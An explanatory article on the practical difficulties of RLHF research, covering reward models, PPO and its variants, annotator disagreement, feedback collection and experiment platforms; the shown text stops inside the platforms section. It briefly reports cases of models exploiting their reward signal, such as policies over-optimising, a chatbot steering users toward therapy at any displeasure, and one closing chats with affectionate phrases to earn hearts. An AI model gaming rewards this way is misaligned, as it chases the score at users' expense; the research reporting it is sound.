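# Why research on reinforcement learning from human feedback is hard to implement and reproduce

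## The parts of an RLHF experiment

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to what the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to raise that number. For many goals, nobody knows how to write this function. Good summaries and tidy backflips by a simulated robot are hard to define in code, but almost anyone who sees two attempts can pick the better one. RLHF collects these choices, fits a model that predicts them, and uses that model's output as the reward.

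*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled it up to deep neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. The best-known version is now the one OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

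RLHF is now one of several stages that follow a language model's pretraining, its initial training on a very large body of text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it between training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. Lambert also warns that published results in the field are often "noisy and hard to reproduce". An RLHF run combines human participants, up to four neural networks and a reinforcement learning algorithm. Following one prompt through all of them is the easiest way to see how they depend on each other.

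### From a prompt to a preference pair

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts and prints one post with several summaries. The writer of the post is 22, has been with a girlfriend for five years, has developed feelings for a friend and wants them to go away. The model has to summarise the post in a sentence or two.

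A pretrained model does this badly because it has only learned to continue text. Given this post, it generates an imaginary reply to the writer, which repeats itself and then breaks off. The pipeline therefore begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to many prompts, and the model trains on them by predicting the next word, as it did in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

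Next, the SFT model writes two summaries of the same post. The summaries usually differ because the software picks each token (a word or a fragment of one) at random, using probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token. An annotator reads the post and both summaries and marks the better one. The prompt, the two outputs and the label together form a preference pair. Annotators can also rank more than two outputs. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

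### The reward model

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. Training fits the scores to the preference pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

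Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the score that a reward model with weights $\phi$ gives to answer $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. The function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

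The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over that set.

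For the Reddit post, the largest reward model that Huang and colleagues trained gives −3.42 to a summary from an SFT model and −1.66 to a summary written by a person. The difference of 1.76 implies a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.76})$, or about 85%, that an annotator would prefer the human summary. The loss on this pair is 0.16 if the annotator prefers the human summary and 1.92 if the annotator prefers the other one. The larger loss makes training shift the weights more, towards scoring the SFT model's summary higher.

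The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a negative score means nothing until someone fixes a zero point. Before reinforcement learning began, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also assumes that all annotators share a single scale of quality, so it can represent two groups with opposite tastes only as noise. And it assumes that annotators almost never choose wrongly when one answer is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought this second assumption unrealistic, so their version includes a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

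Researchers train a reward model mainly because people don't have time to score every output. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on about 93,000 comparisons, and the reinforcement learning stage then needed scores for a million summaries. Kaufmann and colleagues add that training the reward model separately from the policy lets researchers use ordinary supervised learning for the reward model and test it on its own before training any policy against it.

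### The reward after the penalty

Reinforcement learning now trains a copy of the SFT model to write answers with higher scores. The model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. A second copy of the SFT model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays frozen. The reward for an answer combines the score with a deduction:

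$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The deduction is called the KL penalty. The logarithm, averaged over many answers from the policy, equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. When training starts, the policy and the reference are identical, so the logarithm is zero and the policy receives the full score.

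After reinforcement learning, one of Huang and colleagues' smaller policies wrote a summary of the Reddit post that scored 2.87. Suppose, with invented figures, that the logarithm of this summary's probability is −30 under the policy and −50 under the reference model, a difference of 20. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value Huang and colleagues used, the penalty is $0.05 \times 20 = 1.0$, which leaves a reward of 1.87. A log difference of 20 means that the summary is almost 500 million times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. For a summary of 40 tokens, that is an average factor of about 1.65 per token. At a difference of roughly 57, the penalty would cancel the score.

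The penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason and adds that without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. A policy that moves too far can also produce text that scores well but reads badly. If continued training raises the reward model's score while quality as people judge it falls, researchers call this over-optimisation. The penalty makes it less likely, but too high a $\beta$ stops the policy from improving, and too low a $\beta$ lets it exploit the reward model's errors.

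### Updating the policy with PPO

The classic pipeline uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed this algorithm on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The policy generates a batch of rollouts (here, summaries), and the training code updates the policy's weights several times on that batch, then repeats with a new batch. Reusing each batch saves a lot of computation because generating text is slow. It also creates a difficulty, because after the first update the policy in training is no longer the one that wrote the summaries.

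To decide which tokens to make more likely, PPO needs an advantage for each one, an estimate of how much better things went than expected after that token. The expectation comes from a fourth network, the value model $V$, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. The advantage accumulates the errors in its successive predictions:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

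The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and $R_t$ is the reward at token $t$. In RLHF this reward is normally just the token's share of the KL penalty, with the reward model's score added at the last token. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually 1 for language models, so later rewards count in full. The parameter $\lambda$, 0.95 in the setup of Huang and colleagues, controls the weight of later prediction errors. Without a value model, every token in a high-scoring summary would get equal credit, including the poor ones, and the updates would be much noisier.

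PPO then compares the current policy with the one that generated the batch, through a probability ratio, and clips that ratio:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The action $a_t$ is the token that the policy chose, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that generated the batch, and $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the tokens in the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Training maximises $L^{\text{CLIP}}$.

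Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy sampled it and has an advantage of +1. Raising its probability to 0.12 raises both the ratio and the objective to 1.2. Raising it further, to 0.15, does not increase the objective, because the clipped term stays at 1.2. If the advantage is −1 instead and the probability has still risen to 0.15, the unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. The objective uses the minimum, −1.5, so lowering the probability still improves it. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to push a probability further in the direction the advantage favors, but keeps the incentive to reverse a change in the wrong direction.

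Clipping does not cap the probability ratio itself, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states explicitly. Because all tokens share the same weights, an update made for one token can push another token's ratio well past 1.2. Clipping still helps a great deal in practice. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. It was −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random.

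The ratio and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both compare the policy with an earlier version of itself. The ratio uses the policy that generated the current batch, which changes with every new batch, while the penalty uses the reference model, which stays fixed for the whole run.

| Model | Job during PPO | Trained or frozen | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Trained | SFT model |
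| Value model | Predicts the final reward from a partial answer | Trained | Reward model |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen | SFT model |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | Frozen | SFT model, then trained on preference pairs |

As the last column shows, all four networks usually descend from an SFT model, so a mistake in SFT can affect every later stage. Networks marked "frozen" stay fixed only within a run. Ouyang and colleagues note that researchers can collect new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs, train a new reward model and repeat the process.

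### Methods that drop or replace parts

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the reward model, the value model and the sampling of new answers. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Solving this relation for $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The Bradley-Terry loss then applies to the policy directly:

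$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the difference in log probabilities used in the KL penalty. It grows as the policy makes the answer $y$ more likely relative to the reference model.

Training needs the policy, the frozen reference model and a fixed file of preference pairs.

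Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes only the value model from PPO, keeping the ratio, clipping and reference model. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) presented it as a variant of PPO that uses less memory. The saving is large because the value model is typically the same size as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The policy generates a group of answers to one prompt, and the group's mean reward replaces the value model's estimate as the baseline (*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, 2025). Each answer's advantage is its reward minus this mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the answer receives that advantage. If two of four answers earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

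Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF objective but obtains the reward from a function that checks, for example, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This stage therefore needs no annotators or preference pairs. The method works only where a program can recognise a good answer, which rules out judging the tone of a reply or the quality of most summaries. RLVR supplies the reward and is often used with GRPO, which turns rewards into updates. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) reports that most RLVR systems use GRPO.

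### The same scheme in games and simulators

Christiano and colleagues worked with agents that act in an environment step by step. Their annotators watched two video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and marked the left or the right as better, the two as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The reward model assigns a number to every step, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to the totals:

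$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(o_t^1,a_t^1) - \sum_t r(o_t^2,a_t^2)\Big)$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the clips, $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it does. With 900 such comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright, a behaviour for which no reward function was available. The researchers gave the feedback for that demonstration themselves, so it says little about how well hired annotators would have done. The scheme remains in use: Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos (2026), in *Themis*, fit the same formula to pairs of clips in their software for experiments of this kind.

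The two settings do differ in some ways. An agent in a simulator usually starts from random behaviour, and each action changes the situation it faces next, whereas a language model in the classic pipeline starts out competent, and a complete episode is one prompt, one answer and one score. The timing of feedback also differs. In the 2017 experiments, three processes ran at the same time: the agent acted and learned, people compared recent clips, and the reward model trained on the growing set of labels. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start, in tests with computer-generated labels, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On the game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely. Experiments with agents therefore need people who can answer throughout the run, and software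 that exchanges clips and answers with them while training continues.

### The obstacles that researchers name

Several groups have listed the difficulties of this work to motivate their own code or tools. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) named the cost of collecting human data, the lack of trustworthy evaluation and the absence of reference implementations (tested code that others can compare against and modify). Huang and colleagues wrote that open-source developers had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's pipeline because subtle implementation details affect training stability, outputs are hard to judge (their example is 800 lines of generated code), and runs take so long that each correction is slow.

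Chouliaras and colleagues describe two barriers to RLHF research on agents other than language models. Existing frameworks are often proprietary, or built so closely around one set of environments that researchers cannot easily adapt them. The infrastructure for gathering human feedback is also fragmented, and most of it serves language models and offers little support for participants who need to interact with an agent in real time.

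## Collecting feedback from real people

A preference label depends partly on who gave it, when, and in answer to which question, but reward model training treats it as a fact about what people prefer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who scored the same chatbot reply to the word "Hello" on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A researcher who compares two training algorithms using labels from different weeks or different websites may therefore be measuring a difference in the labels, which can't be set to a chosen value as a learning rate can.

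### What changes a person's answer

In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) name six influences on the quality of feedback. They expect that studies with human participants can isolate three of them (the type of feedback, the task and the stage of training). Such studies can only partly measure the other three (personality, knowledge and mental effort), because each is hard to separate from other influences.

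| Influence | Example | How far a study can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of feedback | People may compare two clips more reliably than they rate one | Assign people at random to compare or to rate the same clips |
| Task | Some tasks have many routes that are almost equally good | Give similar groups different tasks |
| Stage of training | Early clips show random movement, late clips differ in details | Show clips from saved early and late policies |
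| Personality | An easily frustrated person may judge more harshly as a session goes on | Partly: a questionnaire can measure it, but nobody can assign it |
| Knowledge | A chess player notices a blunder that a beginner misses | Partly: experts also find the work less tiring |
| Mental effort | A person may stop watching long clips carefully | Partly: harder clips also demand more knowledge |

Metz and colleagues also suggest how these influences could enter the mathematics. They use a coefficient, written here as $\kappa$, for how closely a person's choices follow that person's preferences. For a preference pair, it multiplies the difference in scores:

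$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[\,r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\,]\big)$$

The two Reddit summaries in the earlier example had scores 1.76 apart. An annotator prefers the better one 85% of the time with $\kappa = 1$ and 71% of the time with $\kappa = 0.5$, and chooses at random with $\kappa = 0$. Most researchers assume a value for $\kappa$. Metz and colleagues propose to estimate it as a weighted sum of contributions from the six separate influences, but they concede that fixing one influence and averaging over all the others is generally infeasible. Testing every combination of the six, with only three levels for each, would require 729 conditions. The studies surveyed by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* generally used fewer than 20 annotators.

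Label quality can also change during a session. Annotators give worse labels when they are tired, so if everyone sees the clips in the same order, the last clips get the worst labels. Randomizing the order spreads the worse labels across all the clips but doesn't remove them. Practice improves labels, since annotators may not know the environment at first and then see it hundreds of times. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in this setting, although survey researchers have found that people answer very differently late in a long questionnaire.

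People take anywhere from seconds to minutes to answer. In the 2017 experiments on games and simulated robots, one annotator's departure from the usual schedule disrupted training on a task. Researchers can correct misunderstandings more easily when they are in the room with annotators, while remote studies rely on long guidelines or a chat channel. Some mistakes come from the interface. Kaufmann and colleagues describe annotators who could not judge depth in a flat video, so the reward model failed to capture the behaviour the researchers wanted. More annotators would not have helped, because they would all have had the same problem judging depth.

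### How the question shapes the label

The best controlled evidence on interfaces comes from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). They start with the formula for pairs of clips, which assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger partial return (the sum of its rewards). People may instead judge by regret, which is how far the agent's decisions fall short of the best available ones.

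In one published example, a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the destination is ten moves away. One clip shows three moves in the wrong direction to pick up the only coin, and the other shows three moves towards the destination. The detour has the higher partial return (the total reward within the clip), −2 against −3. But the best total still possible is 35 after the detour and 40 on the direct route, so a person who judges how good the decisions are prefers the direct route. If training assumes that people compare partial returns, it will wrongly treat this preference as evidence that the direct clip earned more reward than the detour.

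Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the reward values and then randomly assigned them to conditions. In one experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but their labels shifted significantly towards whichever number they saw. Real annotators can't see these numbers, because computing them requires the reward function that RLHF is trying to learn. Teaching people to judge clips by one of the two rules, partial return or regret, also shifted their labels towards that rule, with ten people per condition. Changing only the question on the screen had a significant effect for some combinations of rule and setting.

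When participants learned a rule on one task and then labelled a different one, only the training in partial return carried over. The researchers suspect fatigue, and the people trained in regret reported more trouble focusing. Labels that fitted a formula better also did not always produce a better reward model. Training people to follow regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often, while training them to follow partial return gave comparatively poor results.

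The evidence on the effect of wording is less controlled for language models. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.00% of pairs when they judged helpfulness separately, 66.53% when they judged safety separately, and 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

The wording can also affect the finished model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot and then pick the more harmful of two replies. The labels marked what the model should avoid but provided few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. At one stage, many of their policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Asking for the less harmful reply also caused problems, because some crowdworkers found it confusing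 to look for harmless replies while trying to provoke harmful ones, and made errors. According to work by Ali and colleagues cited in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), the rating scale, the mix of annotators and the treatment of disagreements can change the trained model too.

### How often annotators agree

Agreement rates roughly measure how much labels vary from person to person. When people choose between two outputs, random choices would agree half the time. The main early figures come from Bai and colleagues, the InstructGPT project of Ouyang and colleagues, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* by Stiennon and colleagues (2020). Huang and colleagues later rebuilt the experiment on Reddit posts from that last paper.

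| Study | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with each other, on the training data | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers, on summaries from one model | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other, on the same summaries | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who labelled the training data, with each other | 72.6% |
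| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who labelled none of it, with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |

Annotators who agree with each other on 72% of pairs can each be right more often than that. If every pair has a correct answer, and each annotator independently finds it with probability $p$, then two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72$, which gives $p \approx 0.83$. The majority of three such annotators would be right about 92% of the time, and would agree with an equally reliable researcher on about 78% of pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar result when they took the majority of three labels, which raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They still collected one label per pair for most of their data, to cover more pairs.

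This calculation treats all pairs as equally hard, but their difficulty varied. Agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest pairs. In the hardest pairs, both summaries came from the same trained policy. Two researchers who discussed their choices agreed about 95% of the time, so some of the disagreement probably came from missed details rather than differences in taste.

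Results may also depend on who the annotators are. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by people in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the group left out, so changing the people made a small difference within this one team of contractors. The comparison doesn't show what would happen with annotators from a different country or profession.

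Agreement rates from different studies are often impossible to compare. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that they agreed with their annotators 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another. But the annotators were choosing the best of several outputs, so chance agreement was well below the 50% expected when choosing between two.

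Annotators still disagree in newer studies. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, 16 carefully screened annotators compared pairs of answers, and their agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the kind of task. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 chatbot answers. Agreement between one person and the average of the others was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowdworkers sorted texts into categories for political research. Their agreement with the human coders was consistently low, even though each person was given only 20 texts to limit fatigue.

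Disagreement between people could reflect real differences in taste, but that makes it harder to explain why one person would rate similar prompts differently. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this inconsistency in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, by comparing the scores each person gave to similar prompts. Scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator rated the harm of instructions for overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

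The less consistent half of the annotators in PluriHarms also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Dropping highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a researcher could not have used a questionnaire to screen out inconsistent annotators.

These results call for some caution. The annotators scored single items, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people's preferences are probably stable when one of two answers is clearly better. Software judged which prompts were similar, and the closer analysis of wording in PluriHarms used seven pairs of prompts. It is also unclear what to do about inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether dropping them improves a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out annotators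 with low agreement did not help, and that most of their attempts to filter the data made the reward model less accurate.

### Annotators who use language models

Since 2022, researchers have also worried that the people they pay may be passing the work to a chatbot. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers that came from a language model. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, which suggests that less experienced researchers overlook some cases.

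The survey counts researchers who noticed the problem, so it does not show how common the problem is. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 estimate in which 34% of participants on the recruitment website Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Nine respondents used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

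Researchers mostly rely on writing style and suspiciously fast answers to detect when participants use language models. They usually try to prevent it with warnings and attention checks, and some block copying and pasting. These measures reduce the practice but do not eliminate it.

These figures all concern written answers, so they apply fairly directly to the example answers people write for SFT and to the chat messages crowdworkers wrote for Bai and colleagues. A preference label is a single click with no writing style to inspect, so the only clue is timing. If annotators ask a chatbot which answer is better, the reward model learns the chatbot's preferences, and the researcher has unknowingly run an experiment with simulated annotators.

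### Keeping people and training in step

In online RLHF, the policy produces the items to be labelled while it learns, whereas most labelling projects start with a fixed set. People need to judge the policy's current behaviour because the reward model is unreliable on outputs unlike those it has seen. Recruitment, the interface and the training run therefore have to keep the same pace. The policy trains against an outdated reward model if annotators are slow, and the researcher pays people to wait if training is slow.

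For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues trained a new policy roughly every week, gave it to crowdworkers, collected comparisons and trained a new reward model. As the answers improved, the comparisons became harder. Their final reward model predicted 74% of choices between answers from the earliest models but 67% between answers from the newest ones.

To test whether the fresh data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the earliest models, and the other was an even mixture of early, intermediate and recent comparisons. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The amount of data can't explain this preference, since it was the same for both policies. But the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought its quality had probably improved,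 so the recent comparisons may have been better partly because better annotators made them.

An experiment that collects feedback from people cannot be rerun exactly. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the situation in which a person gives feedback as a combination of three states: the person's, including knowledge and exhaustion, the interface's and the agent's. A researcher can restore the agent from a saved copy and the interface from its code, but the people will have learned the task or left. Small differences also grow, because one changed label alters the reward model, which alters the policy, which then produces different clips that the old labels no longer match and that people have to judge again.

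Using stored data avoids much of the difficulty of collecting feedback during training. The researcher collects clips or answers in advance, people label them once, and any number of training runs can use the same file. Researchers can then compare two algorithms on identical labels, and another laboratory can check the result without hiring labelers. Metz and colleagues prefer this mode in their own system, since training an agent during the session "might require careful synchronization or tuning". They suggest storing clips from agents of different skill levels to imitate the progress of a training run.

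A stored file of human feedback only partly imitates live feedback, because nobody can correct the policy when it discovers a behaviour that is missing from the file. This is how the Pong agent of Christiano and colleagues ended up playing endless rallies. A stored file also fixes the instructions, the interface and the group of annotators, so researchers cannot use it to test whether a result depends on them.

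### Hiring, pay and privacy

Before collecting labels, researchers have to find people who can do the task. *HREF* accepted only native English speakers with a degree and an approval rating above 99% on Prolific. It gave 50 of them ten easy comparisons, required nine correct answers, and kept 16 people, who were paid $16 an hour. Stiennon and colleagues paid annotators to complete a training stage, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and continued to check them on shared questions. Bai and colleagues instead chose people by the quality of their writing. About 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of their early data, so the tastes of a small group strongly influenced it.

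Light screening of crowdworkers can be expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people interpret the word "they", the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers. The researchers had already paid all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples and were more accurate.

Paying annotators more is fair to them, but there is little evidence that it improves their labels. Kaufmann and colleagues cite several studies in which bonuses for good performance did not improve quality, and others in which higher wages increased only the amount of work. The method of payment also matters, because someone paid per task has a reason to hurry. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons a person completed. When one of Bai and colleagues' chatbots was slow, crowdworkers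 complained that they were earning less, and the researchers raised the rate.

University researchers also usually need approval from an ethics board, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues obtained for their experiments. The board approves a particular procedure, so changing the interface partway through a study can require another review.

Privacy limits what researchers can share. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could publish their participants' preferences because the clips showed a vehicle on a grid. Ouyang and colleagues got most of their prompts from OpenAI's customers. They took customer data only from a test interface that notified customers about this use, and they removed personal information from the training prompts. Even after such filtering, a company may be unable or unwilling to release real conversations, and no one else can use the labels without them.

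### Learning from live users

A company with a popular chatbot can use feedback from its users instead of recruiting people. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart emojis that users of its assistant attach to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers built a dataset of one million examples, 10% of which had a heart, and trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive one. If those 100,000 hearts were all distinct, collecting them took about 100 million messages.

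They also used live traffic to check the reward model against what users did next. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. They then trained three policies that gave predicted hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger one, and randomly assigned users to them. The rate of hearts was 9.7% higher with the small weight and 28% higher with the larger one than with no weight.

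Each policy answered at least a million prompts in this test. At the usual rate, a million replies receive about 1,000 hearts, and a 28% increase adds 280, far more than chance would produce. A university group that managed to collect 10,000 prompts per policy would expect about 10 hearts for one and 13 for the other, and couldn't tell whether the difference was due to chance.

The signal has serious weaknesses. Hearts are concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users seldom give one to a refusal, even when refusing is right. Han and colleagues found that helpfulness and safety scores fell as the weight on hearts increased. With too much weight, the model learned to end conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". The 28% increase is weak evidence that users were better served, because it measures the behaviour that the training rewarded.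 Users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to still be active a week later, but that correlation does not show that extra hearts gained through training mean the same thing.

Outside researchers cannot check most of this because they have no access to the conversations or users, and because Han and colleagues removed the numbers from their plot of predicted against actual hearts.

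## Platforms for experiments with human participants

University researchers rarely have a popular chatbot whose users can supply feedback, so they have to recruit people, show them what an agent did and feed their answers back into training. Since 2023, several groups have released software for this that other researchers can adapt, including RLHF-Blender, Uni-RLHF, CREW, SHARPIE and Themis. These five platforms were all built for agents in games and simulators.

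### From stored behaviour to a label

Before someone can compare two short clips of a simulated robot learning to hop, the platform has to choose the clips from a large store of past behaviour. In RLHF-Blender, by Metz and colleagues, a component called the sampler makes this choice. It can pick clips at random, show increasingly skilled behaviour, or look for clips on which the reward model has a high loss. It can also switch between these methods during a session.

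The choice of which pairs people compare can matter a great deal when labels are scarce. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected 100 human comparisons with each of several sampling methods. On one dataset from a hopping robot, the policy trained with random pairs scored 42.8, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The score rose to 63.3 when they trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which those models disagreed most. Both figures are averages over three training runs.

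Next, the platform has to turn the chosen data into video, because the store usually holds only numbers such as joint angles. Themis (Chouliaras et al.) uses a second copy of the simulator for this. If the simulator is deterministic, the software sets it to the first state of the clip and replays the recorded actions. If the simulator has random elements, replaying the actions could produce different states, so the software has to set it to each recorded state in turn. The platform may also need to change the camera view, as Uni-RLHF did in some standard environments so that people could see the movement better.

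The participant then watches the clips and gives feedback on them. RLHF-Blender has a slider for ratings, a drag-and-drop list for rankings, a control for picking a moment and suggesting a different action, and a brush for marking important parts of an image. Researchers can switch each of these off. To repeat the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, for example, they would keep only the ranking list and limit it to two clips.

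Finally, the platform records the answer, translates it into a format that the training code can read, and passes it to the reward model.

### One format for five kinds of feedback

Translation is simple if everyone compares two clips. It becomes harder when some people give ratings and others correct the agent's actions. Metz and colleagues therefore write every judgment as a record with four parts:

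$$\text{feedback} = \langle\,\text{targets},\ \text{level},\ \text{information},\ \text{metadata}\,\rangle$$

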